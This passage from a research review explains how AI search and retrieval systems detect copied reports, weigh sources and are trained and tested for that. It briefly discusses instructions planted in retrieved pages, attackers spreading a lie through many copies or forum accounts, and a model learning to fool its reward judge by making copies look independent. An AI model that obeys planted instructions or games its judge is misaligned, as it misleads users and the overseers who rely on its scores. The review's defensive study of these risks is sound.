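A score below 0.4 marks the article as a copy. This cutoff caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. Some general methods of comparing text separated the two groups about as well. But none of them worked well on journalists' rewrites of a shared source, and the new-details test caught only 17% of these. A journalist who rewrites a press release usually adds some names or figures, so the article looks new even if its main claim came from the release.

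To test the whole process, the researchers inserted claims into real news articles and had phi4 and Llama 3.2 judge them. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted when it saw all the reports and when it saw only the earliest report from each detected group.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
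| False, reprinted | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, reworded | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two outlets that coordinated | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

Removing copies worked much better than the note for these two models. However, the share of true claims that Llama 3.2 accepted fell by ten percentage points, because repetition had been raising its acceptance of true claims too. Removing copies also didn't help against outlets that had agreed to publish the same lie in separately written articles. An attacker who controls several forum accounts could likewise spread one lie by giving each account a different story.

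The figures for reprints are too favourable because the researchers had used the same detector to find the groups of reprints. In an earlier simulation, where each copy had an 8% chance of escaping detection, phi4's acceptance of copied lies fell only from 57% to 33%. With ten copies, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) that at least one escapes and looks like a second source. An attacker can raise that chance by making more copies.

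This is also why simply requiring two independent sources did badly. In the simulation, accepting any claim found in two detected groups let through 57% of copied lies and rejected the half of true claims that came from only one source.

If accepted claims become training data, removing duplicates after the judge has accepted them may be too late. In the simulation, a small model trained on every copy absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people, and one trained on each claim once absorbed 83%. Most of the benefit of removing copies came from preventing the judge from accepting the lies.

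Metales and colleagues point out that their new-details test can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", because both contain the same names. A system should check whether two reports contradict each other before it discards one. If a local paper adds a witness's account to an agency story, the system should keep that account, even if it counts the rest of the article as a copy.

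### Finding Wikipedia's copies

Copies of Wikipedia are easier to trace than most because the original's history is public. If a website's paragraph matches a Wikipedia revision from March 2021 better than the current article, it is probably an old copy. Software should compare a suspected mirror with earlier revisions as well as the latest one. It should also check that the wording appeared on Wikipedia first, since Wikipedia's editors sometimes copy other sites.

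Shared mistakes are especially useful clues to copying. Two writers working independently will often give the same correct date, but they are much less likely to make the same odd error. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that Wikipedia and Grokipedia both said an Indian power station was "Commissioned on 1996". Grokipedia's page didn't credit Wikipedia.

Once the software has identified a mirror, it should not count the mirror's agreement with Wikipedia as further evidence, and it should usually ignore disagreement too. If Wikipedia's editors have corrected the bridge's date from 1913 to 1911, a mirror that still gives 1913 is repeating the version they rejected. A system that counted the mirror as a separate source might tell users that sources disagree when one is just out of date.

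### When a copy becomes the citation

Copying is harder to detect when the copy returns to Wikipedia as a reference. Suppose that in 2019 an anonymous editor adds, without a source, that the bridge opened in 1911. In 2021 a journalist copies the date from Wikipedia into a newspaper article. In 2022 another editor notices the missing reference and cites that article. This is circular citation, in which a claim's only apparent support comes from the claim itself.

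A reader who opens the reference won't see the problem, because the newspaper does give 1911. The sentence has stood for years with a supporting reference, so it would score well on several of the signals available from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's policy against citing publications that rely on it should prevent this, but editors can apply it only if they realise the journalist got the date from Wikipedia.

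Software can use a Wikipedia page's edit history to find when a claim first appeared, which the current page doesn't show, and compare that date with the cited source's publication date. If the source is newer, it may have copied the claim from Wikipedia. This is only a reason to look further, since editors often add newer references to facts that were already right. If the source is a newspaper article that quotes a council's archive, for example, it is probably good evidence, and the archive would be better still.

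Even a moderate chance of copying can remove much of a reference's value. Suppose that a newspaper doing its own research would print 1911 with a probability of 0.80 if the date were right and 0.08 if it were wrong, a likelihood ratio of 10. If it copied Wikipedia, it would print 1911 either way. With a probability c that it copied, its ratio becomes

(c + (1−c) × 0.80) / (c + (1−c) × 0.08)

The ratio falls to 4.8 if c is 0.1 and to 1.7 if c is 0.5. A system can reduce the newspaper's weight without proving that the newspaper copied, but it shouldn't ignore the newspaper just because copying is possible.

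### Grokipedia as a partial copy

Grokipedia is partly derived from Wikipedia. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of them within days. Fifty-six percent carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. These were very similar to the corresponding Wikipedia articles, averaging 0.90 on a measure of similarity in meaning. The others averaged 0.77, but some contained passages copied word for word.

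Only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's references linked to Wikipedia or its sister sites. A system that looked for shared origins only by following references would have missed this dependence and treated the two encyclopedias as almost entirely separate.

Where Grokipedia's sources differed from Wikipedia's, it more often cited ones that Wikipedia's editors rate poorly. Of its citations, 5.4% were to sites the editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Among articles without the notice about Wikipedia, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of the same articles on Wikipedia. Wikipedia would be expected to do better on its own editors' ratings, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise. But Wikipedia's sources also scored better on separate ratings that combined several experts' assessments.

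Grokipedia has since come to rely less directly on Wikipedia's text, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026), which compared 1,000 pairs of articles on heavily edited topics in September 2026. Grokipedia's articles cited proportionally less academic work and journalism than Wikipedia's, and more user-generated content and publications by campaign groups and think tanks. This makes Grokipedia more independent of Wikipedia but not necessarily more accurate, because its errors may now come from forum posts instead.

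Klonick and DiResta reported in August 2026 that Grokipedia had apparently not changed an article since April 24, and that more than 13,000 suggested corrections were awaiting a decision. Other AI systems kept using it. Klonick and DiResta point to an independent estimate of about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. During those months, chatbots could repeat mistakes that Wikipedia had already corrected and name Grokipedia as the source.

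Grokipedia started processing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). In *Slopopedia lurches back* (2026), the blogger Camestros Felapton noticed that the site had updated prominent biographies but still found many errors on less notable pages. A recent update to the site is therefore weak evidence that any particular article is current.

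The correlation between Wikipedia and Grokipedia varies from article to article. If a Grokipedia sentence about the bridge matches an old Wikipedia revision, a system should count it as a copy of that revision. If the sentence is new and cites the town's archive, the system should open the archive's page and weigh what it finds there.

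## Training and building systems that weigh sources

Once a system has grouped the copies, it still has to weight each remaining source. Builders can set the weights in software before the model answers, describe the source in the prompt, or train the model to judge sources better. Software is the easiest of the three to inspect and correct. Training is harder to check, and some of its reported gains look smaller once the results are broken down.

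### Letting sources check one another

A standard retrieval system picks the passages that best match the question, regardless of who wrote them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes RA-RAG, a system that estimates each source's reliability without an answer key.

RA-RAG searches every source separately and has a language model write one answer from each. If a source has nothing relevant, its answer is "I don't know". The system discards answers that the source's own passages don't support and groups answers that mean the same thing. Each source then casts a weighted vote. The weights come from a set of practice questions:

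1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Take the weighted vote on each question and treat the winning answer as correct.
3. Set each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that match the winners, ignoring "I don't know".
4. Change each source's weight to Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and return to step 2 until the weights settle.

A source that is right one time in N, as if it were guessing among N answers, gets a weight of zero.

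Suppose a town archive, a newspaper and a forum each give opening dates for five bridges. All three agree about one bridge. A majority vote would reject the forum's dates for three others, where the archive and the newspaper agree, and the newspaper's date for the last, where the archive and the forum agree.

| Source | Matches the vote | Reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
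| Newspaper | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Forum | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A second round of voting picks the same winners, so the weights don't change. For a sixth bridge, the archive gives 1911, while the newspaper and the forum give 1913. A simple majority vote would pick 1913, but the weighted vote picks 1911 by 2.0 to 1.6.

In another case, a mirror of the forum replaces the newspaper, and the archive is always right. The forum and its mirror agree about every bridge, so they win every vote and each gets a weight of 2.0. The archive matches them only on the two bridges that the forum got right, and its weight falls to 0.2. For the sixth bridge, 1913 wins by 4.0 to 0.2. Further rounds can't correct this, because the method measures agreement and the copies always agree. According to *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024), Dong and colleagues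 described this copying problem in 2009.

Grouping the copies first gives the forum and its mirror a single vote, which ties them with the archive on the three disputed bridges. To break the tie, somebody has to find out when a few of the bridges opened. Even a handful of checked answers can therefore matter a lot when the sources are few or closely related.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources. In one test with nine sources, honest ones gave factual information 90% of the time and malicious ones 10%. Simple majority voting did much worse once more than four sources were malicious, while RA-RAG continued to perform well. When RA-RAG starts with equal weights, it can withstand a dishonest majority only if the dishonest sources tell different lies, because a coordinated group would win the first vote and gain weight from it.

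Querying every source takes a lot of computation, so RA-RAG can query them from most to least reliable and stop once four have returned relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this used 99% less text and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The researchers also tested RA-RAG on real claims by two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news. It estimated the politicians' reliability at 17.5% and 53.9%, compared with 16.5% and 60.6% based on fact-checkers' verdicts. For the X account, the estimate was 66.0% and the correct figure was 73.8%. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and RA-RAG searched Google News for evidence, so it may partly have been finding verdicts that journalists had already published. It was less accurate on individual posts from the X account because few other sources had covered the same news. Obscure facts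 on a wiki would probably be even harder to judge.

### Describing the source in the prompt

Schlichtkrull proposes giving the model a media background check, a short text about who owns and funds an outlet, its known biases and any fact-checks it has failed. Unlike a reliability score, this text can show why a source might be wrong. One reason for the proposal was that a popular chatbot had denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. A reader who knew who ran the outlet would have had an obvious reason to doubt it.

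A language model starts a background check by listing information about the outlet from memory. The system then searches the web for the outlet's ownership, funding and record, and the model adds the results. Schlichtkrull tested whether these checks helped GPT-4 answer questions about controversial topics and known misinformation from a single web page. Eleven researchers compared answers written with and without a check, and preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without it in 26. They also rated how misled they would feel on a five-point scale, and the average was 1.57 with the check and 2.58 without it.

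This is good evidence that background information changes answers in a way informed readers like. It is weaker evidence that the answers became more accurate, because the researchers relied on their own judgment instead of an answer key. An answer that mentions a source's bias may also seem more careful than it is.

The checks leave out a lot. Schlichtkrull compared them with reports by the volunteers of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that reviews news outlets. GPT-3.5 produced 22.7% of the tested facts from memory and 26.1% with web search. The scoring was imperfect, since the volunteers' reports scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves.

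In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets so that researchers could repeat such tests without paying for searches. The documents improved recall for seven of eight models, but by at most about three percentage points. The best score was 29.9%.

Results were especially poor for local newspapers. Reviewers examined checks on 34 local outlets and gave 71% of them at most 1 out of 3 for informativeness. One model wrote that there was "no public record" of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check. That would also be true of a newspaper that no fact-checker had ever checked, so it is weak evidence that the paper is reliable.

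The problem is worse for an anonymous forum user, who has no known owner or funding. A more useful note would include whether the user is reporting first-hand and how often their earlier claims on the subject were right. A builder would have to collect that track record, since a web search is unlikely to find it.

Background checks also rely on sources that may be wrong. Schlichtkrull accepts that checking those sources, and then the sources behind them, could go on forever. In practice, a builder can attach a reference to each statement about an outlet and leave out statements that nobody can trace to a source.

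### Training a model to ignore repetition

Training can also teach a model to take account of credibility labels on retrieved documents, as in credibility-aware generation, an early method that Pan and colleagues developed in 2024. Hwang and colleagues describe the labels as high or low, depending on the source's reputation. They object that this doesn't work for little-known sources, and that reputable sources can still give bad information. A single label also can't distinguish a dishwasher owner's account of a leak from the same owner's guess about its cause.

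Schuster and colleagues used a method that needs no credibility labels. Their earlier tests had shown that models would abandon a preferred source if a less trusted one repeated itself. To correct this, they made two copies of a model and left one, the teacher, unchanged. The teacher saw two conflicting tables, each with a named source. The other copy, the student, sometimes saw the same tables and sometimes saw one of them twice, and it learned to give the teacher's answer either way. The training minimised

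0.2 × (difference without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference with repetition)

where each difference is between the probabilities that the two copies give to the answers. The first term discourages the student from changing its existing preferences, and the second trains it to ignore the repeated table.

Researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on conflicting claims from newspapers and private individuals. They then tested it on claims from government agencies and social media users, which it hadn't seen in this training. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

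| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against an unnamed source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against a social media user | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. This is strong evidence that resistance to repetition can carry over to new kinds of sources. However, the trained model was also prompted to consider credibility, so the results can't be attributed to training alone. In the second row, the preference for government sources nearly tripled, although the aim was to leave it unchanged.

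The method's main weakness is that it treats the original model's preferences as correct. If the original model trusts a careless agency too much, the student learns to do the same. The method is useful for removing one known fault, but it can't teach a model which sources deserve trust.

### Training towards a calculated probability

If the prompt contains each source's record and says which reports are copies, a program can calculate the right answer for the model to train on. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, did this with invented yes-or-no questions. Their prompts gave the starting probability, how often each source had been right and wrong, and which reports only repeated an earlier one.

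Their calculation assumes that every level of reliability is equally likely before anyone checks a source. If the source has then been right c times and wrong w times, the likelihood ratio for one new observation is

(c + 1) / (w + 1)

A source that was right seven times out of eight has a ratio of 8/2, or 4. One that was right four times out of eight has a ratio of 1, so its claims don't change the system's confidence. An unchecked source also has a ratio of 1. This default is cautious, and a builder who knows that similar accounts are usually right could start from their record instead.

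If the source with a ratio of 4 makes a second, separate observation that agrees with the first, the combined ratio is (8 × 9)/(2 × 3), or 12. Multiplying 4 by 4 would give 16, which is too high because both observations depend on the same uncertain estimate of the source's reliability. If somebody merely repeats the first report, the ratio stays at 4.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models on these probabilities. They then tried a second method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, which also penalizes the model if a copied report changes its answer, if a new observation has the wrong effect after a series of copies, or if the order of the reports matters. The errors below are in natural logarithms of the odds, so an error of 1 means the odds are wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

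| Test | Qwen3-4B, probabilities only | With penalties | Phi-4-mini, probabilities only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in responding to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Average change after eight copies | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

The penalties almost eliminated the effect of copies. The models could have done this by ignoring all later reports, so the researchers compared copies with new observations that looked similar. Qwen3-4B's answers separated the two by about 3% of the correct amount without the penalties and 78% with them.

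The improvement carried over to new source names and subjects, and to longer chains of copies. It was smaller when the starting probabilities and source records contained numbers that weren't in the training data. The models had therefore learned to ignore reports labeled as copies better than they had learned the arithmetic. They also relied on the prompt for those labels, which real web pages rarely include, so a builder would still need software to find the copies.

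An easier approach would be to train on the true answers and let the model work out the probabilities. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a different problem, recommending flights to a user whose preferences gradually became clear. One model learned to copy a program that applied Bayes' rule to the evidence so far, and another learned the user's true choices. On new cases, the first model agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%.

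The comparison gives the first model an advantage, since the researchers scored it against the program it had learned from. But there is good reason to expect the same result with sources. A bad source is sometimes right by luck, and training on the truth then rewards the model for relying on it. These cases should average out over enough examples, but training on a calculated probability avoids them from the start.

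### What happens when only correct answers earn a reward

Reinforcement learning has a model try a task repeatedly and strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. If the reward depends only on being right, training can make accurate probability estimates worse. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) showed this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small models trained on a text game. A key usually opened a chest, but sometimes the lock had changed and only a hammer would work. After the key failed once, the correct probability of a changed lock was 21%, and after two failures it was 57%.

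The models initially matched these figures closely, putting 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded winning and not accurate probabilities, they won more often but put 10% and 77% on the hammer. A system trained this way might choose the right year for a bridge more often but become overconfident about it.

Reinforcement learning also failed when the models rarely tried the right action. None of 90 runs learned to switch to the hammer after two failures if that switch had appeared in at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original training games. Most learned to switch when the researchers gave them four to eight times as much practice. A model that almost never sides with a forum against an encyclopedia might have the same difficulty, even on subjects where the forum is usually right. This is only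 an analogy from a simple game, but it is a reason to include plenty of cases in training where the forum is right and the encyclopedia is wrong.

A badly chosen reward can make a model respond to a source that supplies no information. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* showed this in experiments that rewarded a model simply for following hints.

### Rewarding answers that use their sources well

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) reward how an answer uses its sources. They began with 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed an automatic correctness check. A third of them cited several pages whose evidence came from a single origin. Another 32 overlooked a conflict among the documents.

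The test is a six-layer decision tree. A judge works down the layers, stops at the first one the answer fails, and gives the answer that layer's number as its score. An answer that passes every layer it reaches scores 7.

| Layer | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing, relevant document for a main claim |
| 2 | Support the claim with at least two cited sources |
| 3 | Use sources whose evidence has at least two separate origins |
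| 4 | Notice any real conflict among the retrieved documents |
| 5 | If the sources agree, claim neither more nor less than they support; if they conflict, state which source supports which side |
| 6 | If they conflict, weigh their authority, date and consistency, or explain why the evidence can't settle the matter |

For the third layer, the judge traces each source's support for the claim back to its "evidence root". Two newspapers that rewrite the same press release share a root, but two reporters who interview witnesses separately each have their own. An article that only summarises what other outlets reported adds no new root.

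The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to act as the judge. They had to construct many of the training examples because few real answers reached the later layers. On 1,160 separate cases, the judge's scores were exactly right 84% of the time, up from 38% before training. The researchers then used these scores as the only reward for training a larger Qwen3 model, which wrote answers from fixed search results. An independent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the larger model's answers to 512 questions before and after this training.

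| Score | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |
| Average score | 2.83 | 4.19 |

Most of the increase came from more answers citing at least two supporting sources, which is all the first two layers require and is much easier than weighing evidence. Among answers that passed those layers, the average rose only from 4.16 to 4.34. If it had stayed at 4.16, the overall average would still have reached 4.02. This comparison is imperfect because the answers that newly passed may have been to harder questions. Independence also improved somewhat. Of the answers that reached the third layer, 35% failed it, down from 43%.

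An answer can also score high and still be wrong, if it accurately cites two independent sources that are both wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend using their test alongside a check of correctness. Their data are mainly in Chinese and come from one service.

A model might also learn to make copied reports look independent, because that would raise its score. Zhao and colleagues describe a check for this. If all the support in a set of documents comes from one original source, no honest answer can score above 3, so a higher score means the judge made a mistake or the model has learned to fool it. They give no results for this check, but a builder could run it throughout training.

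### Rewarding a model for leaving out the bad parts

Search results can mix useful facts with false statements, and sometimes with instructions planted by an attacker, so rejecting a whole page loses the facts too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to use the useful facts and ignore the rest.

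The 1,300 training examples mixed supporting evidence with wrong summaries, outdated statements and planted instructions. A complete and correct answer earned 1 point. An answer lost 1 point if it adopted a forbidden statement, followed a planted instruction or was written without using the search tool. Other wrong or incomplete answers earned 0, and long outputs lost points. In one version of the training, a program graded answers by looking for particular phrases, and in the other, a language model graded them. The table gives the results as percentages.

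| Result | Before training | Phrase-matching reward | Model-judged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 84.9 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Adopted a forbidden statement | 72.6 | 69.2 | 68.9 |
| Followed a planted instruction | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Met every requirement | 22.5 | 25.5 | 26.5 |

None of these changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and each method had only one training run. The scoring program also searched the model's reasoning for forbidden phrases. It was designed to ignore phrases that the model had denied, but it may still have penalised a model for considering a false statement before rejecting it. The results therefore give little reason to expect much from this method as it stands.

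After training, Chen and colleagues found a serious error in their test set. The program that assembled the trusted evidence had sometimes inserted a sentence that didn't support the answer. The error didn't affect the training examples, but correcting it changed the evidence in 233 of the 325 test questions. A model could have failed the original test because the passage it was supposed to trust didn't contain the answer. Builders should read a sample of the evidence they label as trustworthy, even if a program has already checked it.

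### Whose judgment the model learns

The table shows where each method gets its standard for a good source, which limits what the model can learn. It also shows how far each test went beyond familiar sources.

| Method | Where its judgment of sources comes from | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Agreement among the sources | Each new source needs its own estimate |
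| Schlichtkrull | Web pages about the outlet | Disputed questions, with a check written for each source |
| Schuster and colleagues | The original model's preferences | Government agencies and social media users |
| Huang and colleagues | A record of earlier checks, given in the prompt | New names, subjects and chains of copies |
| Zhao and colleagues | A judge that follows written rules | A different judge |
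| Chen and colleagues | Labels attached to each passage | New questions and passages |

A model trained on labels may learn to recognise famous names instead of weighing evidence, much as training on ranked answers taught models to favour a shop by name. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' sixth layer follows a written ranking that puts official documents first and personal blogs last. This ranking is sensible for questions about drug approvals, but not for whether a particular dishwasher leaks.

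Huang and colleagues' training is less likely to have this problem, because the prompt includes each source's record and the model can be right about a source it has never heard of. Builders could go further by giving the same name a good record in some examples and a bad one in others, so that a model that relied on the name would do badly in training. They should also include cases in which an obscure source is right and a famous one is wrong.

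Models can also learn to use formatting as a shortcut. When Zhao and colleagues inserted documents into real search results, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of website clutter found 90.5% of the inserted documents with no false alarms. Those documents often determined the right score, so a model could have learned to recognise their layout instead of judging their evidence. The rule stopped working once the researchers changed the formatting to match the surrounding documents. Anyone who trains a model on tidy encyclopedia articles and messy forum threads needs to take similar care.

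Source labels are also useless if a document's own text can determine them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that naming a source changes how much weight models give a statement, even when nothing confirms the attribution. Software should therefore set the label based on the address it fetched the document from, so that a forum post beginning "According to the town archive" is still labeled as a forum post.

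### A recommended order of work

The evidence favours starting with what software can establish and training the model only if it still makes mistakes.

1. Store each passage's address, author, date and, for a wiki, the history of the sentence. Huang and colleagues' models could discount copies only because the prompt said which reports were copies, and no later step can use information that the system has thrown away.

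2. Group copies before any source votes. In the example with three sources, one mirror was enough to reverse the weights of the archive and the forum.

3. Check a sample of claims from the sources that matter most, with separate records for different kinds of claims. Hwang and colleagues used 200 practice questions for each of their simulated datasets, which is a reasonable size for a first attempt. Cross-checking can then extend the estimates to other sources, with the checked claims showing where agreement is misleading.

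4. Put a short note about the source beside each passage, and compare the answers with and without it. Schlichtkrull's results are encouraging, but Shao and colleagues point to earlier research showing that a model can recognise information about a source's reliability without using it.

5. If the model still misuses the notes, train it on calculated probabilities, and keep some source names and record values out of the training data for testing. Huang and colleagues' results are the best evidence for this step, although they come from small models and invented questions. If repetition is the only problem, Schuster and colleagues' method needs less information.

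6. Leave reinforcement learning until last, and reward both correct answers and good use of sources. Zhao and colleagues' reward greatly improved citation, but Chen and colleagues' results were too weak to justify the expense on their own. During training, a builder should track the model's stated probabilities as well as its score, because rewards for correct answers can make it overconfident.

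## Testing whether a system weighs sources well

Counting correct answers and citations is not enough to show whether these steps have made a system weigh sources better, because a system with no judgment about sources can do well on both. If most retrieved pages are right, a system that accepts all of them will usually answer correctly. A system that ignores them will also usually answer correctly if the questions are about well-known facts it learned in training.

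Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, asked ten models with web search how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains. All ten concluded that ordinary fish oil has hardly any, so grading only their answers would have given them all the same mark. But their sources differed in quality. The two Claude models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and their sources supported everything the researchers checked. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and at least 80% of their citations did not support what the models had written.

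Refusing to answer can also improve a score, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works from November 2026, points out. The share of all questions that a system gets wrong is

share of questions it answers × error rate among its answers

Suppose one system answers half the questions and gets 10% of those wrong, while another answers every question and gets 8% wrong. The first makes mistakes on only 5% of all questions, even though the second gives twice as many answers and a larger share of them are correct.

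### A matched test of switching

The review proposes a more informative test, which it did not run. The tester asks the same question several times with different evidence, deciding in advance which source the system should follow each time. Suppose a system has read that 4,000 vehicles cross a town's bridge each day, according to a 2009 survey.

| New evidence | Source to follow | Right response |
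|---|---|---|
| The council's 2025 survey counted 6,000 | The new survey | 6,000 |
| An unsigned page gives 6,000 and no source, and the figure is false | The 2009 survey | 4,000 as of 2009 |
| A local paper says traffic has grown but gives no figure | Neither is enough | 4,000 as of 2009, probably higher now |
| The unsigned page again, with an instruction to answer from that page | The unsigned page | 6,000, according to the page |

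A system that weighs sources should change its answer to 6,000 when the council gives that figure, but not when the unsigned page does. Both sources give the same figure, so the figure can't explain a difference in the system's behaviour. The instruction to answer from the page tests whether the system is too suspicious. A system that has learned to resist doubtful pages should still be able to report what one states when the user asks.

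The table below compares three imaginary systems on true and false updates. It assumes that a system that doesn't switch keeps its old answer, which is right whenever the update is false.

| System | Switches when the update is true | Switches when it is false | Accuracy if 50% of updates are true | Accuracy if 90% are true | Accuracy if 10% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 90% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 18% |
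| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 50% | 18% | 82% |
| Discriminating | 80% | 15% | 82.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% |

When 90% of the updates are true, the credulous system's accuracy is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), 1.5 points higher than the discriminating one's. A builder who tested both on ordinary search results could easily choose the wrong one. The two switching rates avoid this problem because they don't depend on how many of the updates are true. A builder can also combine them with an estimate of how often new information is true in real use to predict a system's accuracy there.

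The ratio of the two rates measures how strongly a switch supports the new answer. The discriminating system is 80/15, or 5.3, times as likely to switch when the update is true as when it is false, so a user who sees it switch has good reason to believe the new answer. For the credulous and stubborn systems the ratio is 1, so a switch is no evidence for the new answer. The test needs a fair number of cases. With 200 false updates, a measured rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

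Pairing also helps in judging a change to a system, such as adding notes about a wiki's edit history. If the notes correct 12 wrong answers and spoil 2 right ones, the net gain is 10 answers. The net gain is the same if they correct 30 and spoil 20, so the total can hide a lot of damage. The review reports that in ASTUTE RAG, a system that keeps retrieved passages labelled with their origin, the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. Those are net figures, so they don't show how many answers the labels spoiled.

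Existing benchmarks cover parts of this design. The SMeL Test includes questions that no reliable document answers, and WikiContradict and CONFLICTS include questions that call for a qualified answer. But none of them measures, on the same question, how often a system switches to a true update and how often it switches to an equally plausible false one.

### Rating the pages that a system cites

Another approach is to rate the cited pages themselves. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,996 pages from 12 systems: Google Search, three search tools built for AI and eight language models with web search. The 100 test questions came from existing collections and included shopping requests, fact-checks and debates. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, the author's accountability, the owner's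 transparency, the site's reputation and the clarity of the layout. The overall score, out of 100, gives extra weight to relevance, accuracy and neutrality.

GPT-5 came first with 89.1. The other 11 systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4, with Google Search seventh at 79.9. These small differences depend on an automatic judge that the researchers compared with people on only 45 pages. They also used those pages to choose the judge's examples, so the comparison doesn't show how well it scores new pages. Even on the 45 pages, its average error on freshness was 0.91 points out of 5. One of the researchers is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

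SourceBench doesn't score answers, and good sources don't guarantee good answers. Jin and colleagues tested nine systems' answers to a set of reasoning questions. GPT-4o did worst, with 5% exactly right, although it had the fourth-best sources overall. GPT-5 did best, with 18%. This comparison is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that source quality strongly affects answer quality, because it covers only 20 questions and uses source scores averaged over all 100 questions.

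The scoring rules mention neither Wikipedia nor Reddit, and Jin and colleagues give no separate results for wikis or forums. Several of the rules would nevertheless treat them oddly:

- A page with no named author where readers would expect one gets 2 out of 5 for accountability, however many references it has.
- Any page updated within the past year gets 5 for freshness. On a wiki, a corrected comma or an act of vandalism would be enough.
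- Government and university sites automatically get 5 for reputation, but so can any established brand that is more than ten years old, which could include both Wikipedia and Reddit.

A Wikipedia article that somebody vandalised this morning could therefore get full marks for freshness and reputation.

Seo and colleagues rate sources by subject, which makes more sense. They collected 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and put them to ten models from five companies in March and April 2026. This produced 761,495 citations they could evaluate. They used a language model to sort each cited page by subject and type of publisher, then took its suitability score from a fixed table. The rows below come from that table.

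| Subject of the page | Official institution | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Law | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Finance | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Science | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums get the top score for programming because developers there test one another's solutions. But the table puts Wikipedia, Reddit and the programming forum Stack Overflow in the same category. A Wikipedia article on a drug, with references that somebody has checked, gets a 1, the same score as an anonymous comment about the drug. A first-hand account of a side effect also gets a 1, even if the user asked what other patients had experienced.

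A score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure, and 27.1% of citations failed. The rate was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law or finance and 21.1% for other pages. Part of this gap exists because the table gives every wiki or forum page on those three subjects a failing score. The study also missed many pages from forums and question-and-answer sites, which matter most here. These sites often block automated visitors, and the researchers failed to download 67.9% of the pages cited from them. Pages from these sites made up 16.6% of the cited pages but only 8.6% of the pages the researchers could read.

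Models from the same company cited similar kinds of sources. Differences between companies accounted for about 96% of the variation in suitability, which suggests that the search component matters more than the model. Jin and colleagues found a more even split between model and search tool by pairing two DeepSeek models with two search tools. Switching to the better tool alone or the reasoning model alone raised the source score by about six points, but doing both raised it by only four.

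### Checking whether the cited page produced the answer

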